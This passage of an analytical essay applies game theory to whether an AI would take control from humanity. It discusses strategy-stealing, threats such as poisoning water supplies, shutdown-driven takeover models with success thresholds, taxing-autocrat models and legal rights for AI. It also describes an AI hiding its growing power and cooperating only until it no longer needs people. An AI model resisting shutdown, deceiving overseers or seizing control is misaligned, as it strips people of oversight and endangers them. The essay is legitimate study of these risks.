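The proof also seems to omit what an AI could gain by randomizing. Suppose the AI continues until its last two turns and stops on each of those with a probability of 60%. The person knows this but can't see the random draws in advance. If the person moves first, they get 8 points by stopping on turn 7, just before the AI might stop, but average 8.28 by continuing to the end. A person who maximizes their own payoff therefore continues, and the AI averages 9.64. If the AI moves first, it averages 8.64 and the person averages 7.28. So the AI outscores a rational person who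 knows its strategy, whoever moves first.

Even if the theorem were correct, it would weaken premise 3 only slightly. The theorem is about outscoring an opponent, and an AI that loses 9 to 7 has still earned far more than it would have by stopping at once. Premise 3 also requires an AI to win only the contests that decide who has control, not every possible game.

### Could people use the same strategies?

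Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, has described a more general reason for hope, which he calls the strategy-stealing assumption. The name comes from games such as Hex, in which players take turns placing stones and an extra stone never hurts the player who placed it. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then use that strategy too. Both would win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have a winning strategy.

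Applied to AI, the assumption is that people with similar resources and equally capable AI can copy any strategy that an AI with bad goals might use to gain lasting influence. If people and their AI systems began with 90% of the world's resources, they would then keep about 90% of the influence. An unfriendly AI's capability would give it no special advantage, and premise 3 would fail unless that AI already had most of the resources.

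Christiano lists ways the assumption could fail. People may not know how to build equally capable AI that shares their goals. They may also care less than an AI about the distant future, or give resources to an AI that doesn't deserve their trust. Their bodies also make them vulnerable, since people need food, clean air and a mild climate, and a machine may not.

Threats are an exception, because here the possibility that both sides lose makes humanity's position worse. In a zero-sum game, destroying something the other side values is a gain for one's own side, so threats add nothing. When both sides can lose, an AI could threaten to poison a city's water. People might have nothing comparable to threaten in return, and they may also be unwilling to threaten innocent people.

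### Would winning be worth it?

Premise 4 compares an AI's total success if it takes control with its total success if it cooperates. The non-zero-sum objection is strongest here, because an AI might gain a great deal by trading with people, whereas a chess program gains nothing by sparing its opponent.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky (2024) argues that a superintelligent AI would need a motive to leave Earth even a tiny share of the sun's light. He is responding to people who expect such an AI to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the sun's light. He compares asking an AI to leave that much to asking someone with $170 billion for $77, and rich people don't hand out $77 to everyone who asks. He also doesn't think trade would protect people, because their sunlight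 could be worth more to the AI than anything they would make with it, just as the work of many horses was no longer worth the cost of their hay once cars replaced them.

By the same arithmetic, an AI that valued humanity's survival at even a billionth of the sun's output would leave Earth its sunlight. Yudkowsky agrees that an AI that cared about people would spare them, but he doesn't think developers know how to make it care. The comparison also applies only once an AI can use the rest of the sun's light. Until then, Earth's resources would be a much larger share of what it could get.

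An AI may also seek control to protect itself. Saklakov's *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an AI that receives a fixed reward at every step until people shut it down. If it takes over, it loses the first step's reward and perhaps something more, but it removes the risk of shutdown. Suppose the reward is 1 point a step and the AI values each step 1% less than the one before. A successful takeover is then worth 99 points, minus any further loss. If the chance of shutdown is 1% per step, cooperating is worth about 50 points, so the AI takes over unless the further loss exceeds about 49 points.

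Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If a takeover can fail, and failure brings immediate shutdown but no other penalty, the AI has to compare its chance of success with the risk of cooperating.

| Chance of shutdown per step | Value of cooperating | Chance of success that makes a takeover worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91 | above 92% |
| 1% | 50 | above 51% |
| 10% | 9 | above 9% |

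The ability to switch an AI off is one of people's main protections, but an AI that expects to be switched off has less to lose by rebelling. Saklakov also shows that no peaceful equilibrium exists if the AI loses nothing by a takeover, because people who understand this will try to shut it down first. The model leaves out anything the AI might gain from working with people. At a 1% risk of shutdown, cooperation would have to nearly double the AI's reward per step to match a takeover that was certain to succeed and lost the AI nothing.

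### A ruler who taxes

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) is more hopeful because it includes the gains from human work. Its AI cares nothing for people and can take whatever they produce, but if it takes everything, they have little reason to produce more. Suppose it can either take 100 units this year and 10 in every later year, or tax people 40 units every year. Taxing gives it 60 fewer units this year and 30 more in each later year, so it will tax if it values next year's units at least two-thirds as much as this year's.

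Thompson describes other protections. If several powerful AIs control different areas, people can move away from the greediest. If an AI has only one chance to take things, people can produce just enough to live on until it pays in advance for more. He concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions at once: people can't punish the AI, they have nowhere to go, and the AI is impatient.

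Patience has opposite effects in the two models. A patient AI takes over in Saklakov's model because it has a longer future to protect from shutdown, but holds back in Thompson's because it has a longer future in which to collect taxes. In Saklakov's model, an AI that valued each step 10% less than the one before would not take over at a 1% shutdown risk, even if it were certain to succeed. Thompson warns that training AI to be short-sighted, which some researchers have suggested as a safety measure, could encourage it to steal.

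Thompson's result depends on human work remaining valuable. Suppose the AI could use people's land and energy to produce 60 units a year. It would then get more every year by seizing the land and energy than by taxing people, so people would not be safe however patient the AI was. Thompson argues that people would keep a comparative advantage in some tasks, but Yudkowsky's example of the horses shows why this may not be enough to protect them.

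Even Thompson's patient AI dominates people in the sense that it alone decides how much they keep. He compares it to a rational autocrat, and says the same reasoning would lead a slave-owning AI to keep its slaves healthy. The model is a counterexample to premise 4 if the premise means that the AI prefers destroying people to dealing with them, but supports it if the premise means only that the AI prefers to be in charge.

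Another objection draws on relations between species. People could wipe out bees but benefit from keeping them, they swim away from jellyfish, and they mostly ignore plankton. A more capable AI might find it easier to cooperate with people or avoid them, as well as to destroy them. But we can't infer the odds of peace between AI and people from the number of peaceful relationships in nature. Bees do a job that people can't yet do as cheaply another way, and people rarely want to use the plankton's water for something else. Many forest species have done much worse because people wanted their land, although nobody bore them ill will.

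### Legal rights for AI

Salib and Goldstein think people could change the game by changing the law. At present an AI system is the property of the company that made it, which may delete or retrain it at will. A company will want to replace an AI whose goals differ from its own, and the AI will have reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each side either attacks or ignores the other. Their payoffs are those in the earlier table multiplied by a thousand, with attacking in place of defecting, so each side attacks no matter what the other does.

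Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to own property, make contracts and sue, which corporations already have. An AI could then sell a cancer treatment for computing power, for example. Courts can enforce deals of that size, and each side would lose all its future deals by attacking. A treaty wouldn't solve the problem, because the loser of an all-out attack can't go to court afterwards. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be switched off would be enough, because people could withdraw it later and it helps the AI only at people's expense.

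In the units of the earlier table, each side gets 3 if neither attacks, and a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5. If trade adds only 1 point to the peaceful payoff, attacking is still always better than staying peaceful. If it adds 4, each side gets 7 from mutual peace, which becomes an equilibrium. Mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack gets 1 by attacking and 0 by staying peaceful. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Each side does better by staying peaceful if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other will too. If trade adds 2.5 points, the chance must be above two in three. Salib and Goldstein think granting the rights would also help by showing the AI that people intend to cooperate.

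Salib and Goldstein's proposal is for AI of "moderate" power, roughly as capable as people, with a wide range allowed on either side. Suppose an AI becomes strong enough to get 9 points by attacking people who do nothing, and 8 if they fight back. Attacking now gets it more than the 7 points it would get from peace, and people who realise this will want to attack first. Salib and Goldstein accept that cooperation is impossible with an arbitrarily powerful AI, but they think an AI would have to be very powerful before the gains from trade and the losses from fighting stopped mattering. It would have to either win quickly and with few losses, before people could destroy the resources it wanted, or have no use for human labour.

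Property rights could also help an AI reach that point by letting it buy computers, weapons or influence. Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights on the condition that the AI not use its wealth in ways that increase its ability to harm people. They expect that rights, when they make a difference, will reduce the danger more often than increase it. But as in Fearon's example of a shift in power, people who expect the AI to become too powerful to be held to such conditions may prefer to attack while they can still win, and an AI that expects an attack has reason to hide its growing power.

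### Repetition, comparable power and mutual need

Most game theory results that favor cooperation assume that the players will meet again, that neither can eliminate the other without heavy losses, and that each will keep needing the other. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) objects to models in which people and AI get only one turn, because people can show a developing AI over time that they are willing to cooperate. People and AI systems already deal with each other constantly, but a successful takeover would happen only once, and the losers might not be able to retaliate.

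The same paper argues that current AI development doesn't meet the conditions for stable cooperation. Even developers can't see what an AI system values, and the system has no reason to believe that people care about its welfare and no way to respond if they treat it badly. Letting AI systems sue, as Salib and Goldstein propose, would address the last of these problems but wouldn't reveal what the systems value.

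Power could remain comparable for some time if people had capable AI systems on their side, or if rival AIs kept each other in check as in Thompson's model. An alliance against the strongest system would have to form before that system became too strong to stop, and people couldn't count on its copies to join.

For now, AI needs people too, because they build the chips, run the power stations and repair the data centres it depends on. An AI that destroyed humanity today would soon stop running. That protection will weaken as robots learn to do the same work. Salib and Goldstein also warn that the resource an AI lacks most could be something people need to live, such as energy. The AI might then lose more by leaving people enough to survive than it gained from their work.

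If both sides can foresee when the AI will stop needing people, the problem resembles a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round. Uncertainty about the date would make cooperation easier to sustain. But an AI's good behaviour before that date would be weak evidence of what it would do afterwards, because an AI that planned to take over would also have reason to cooperate while it needed people.
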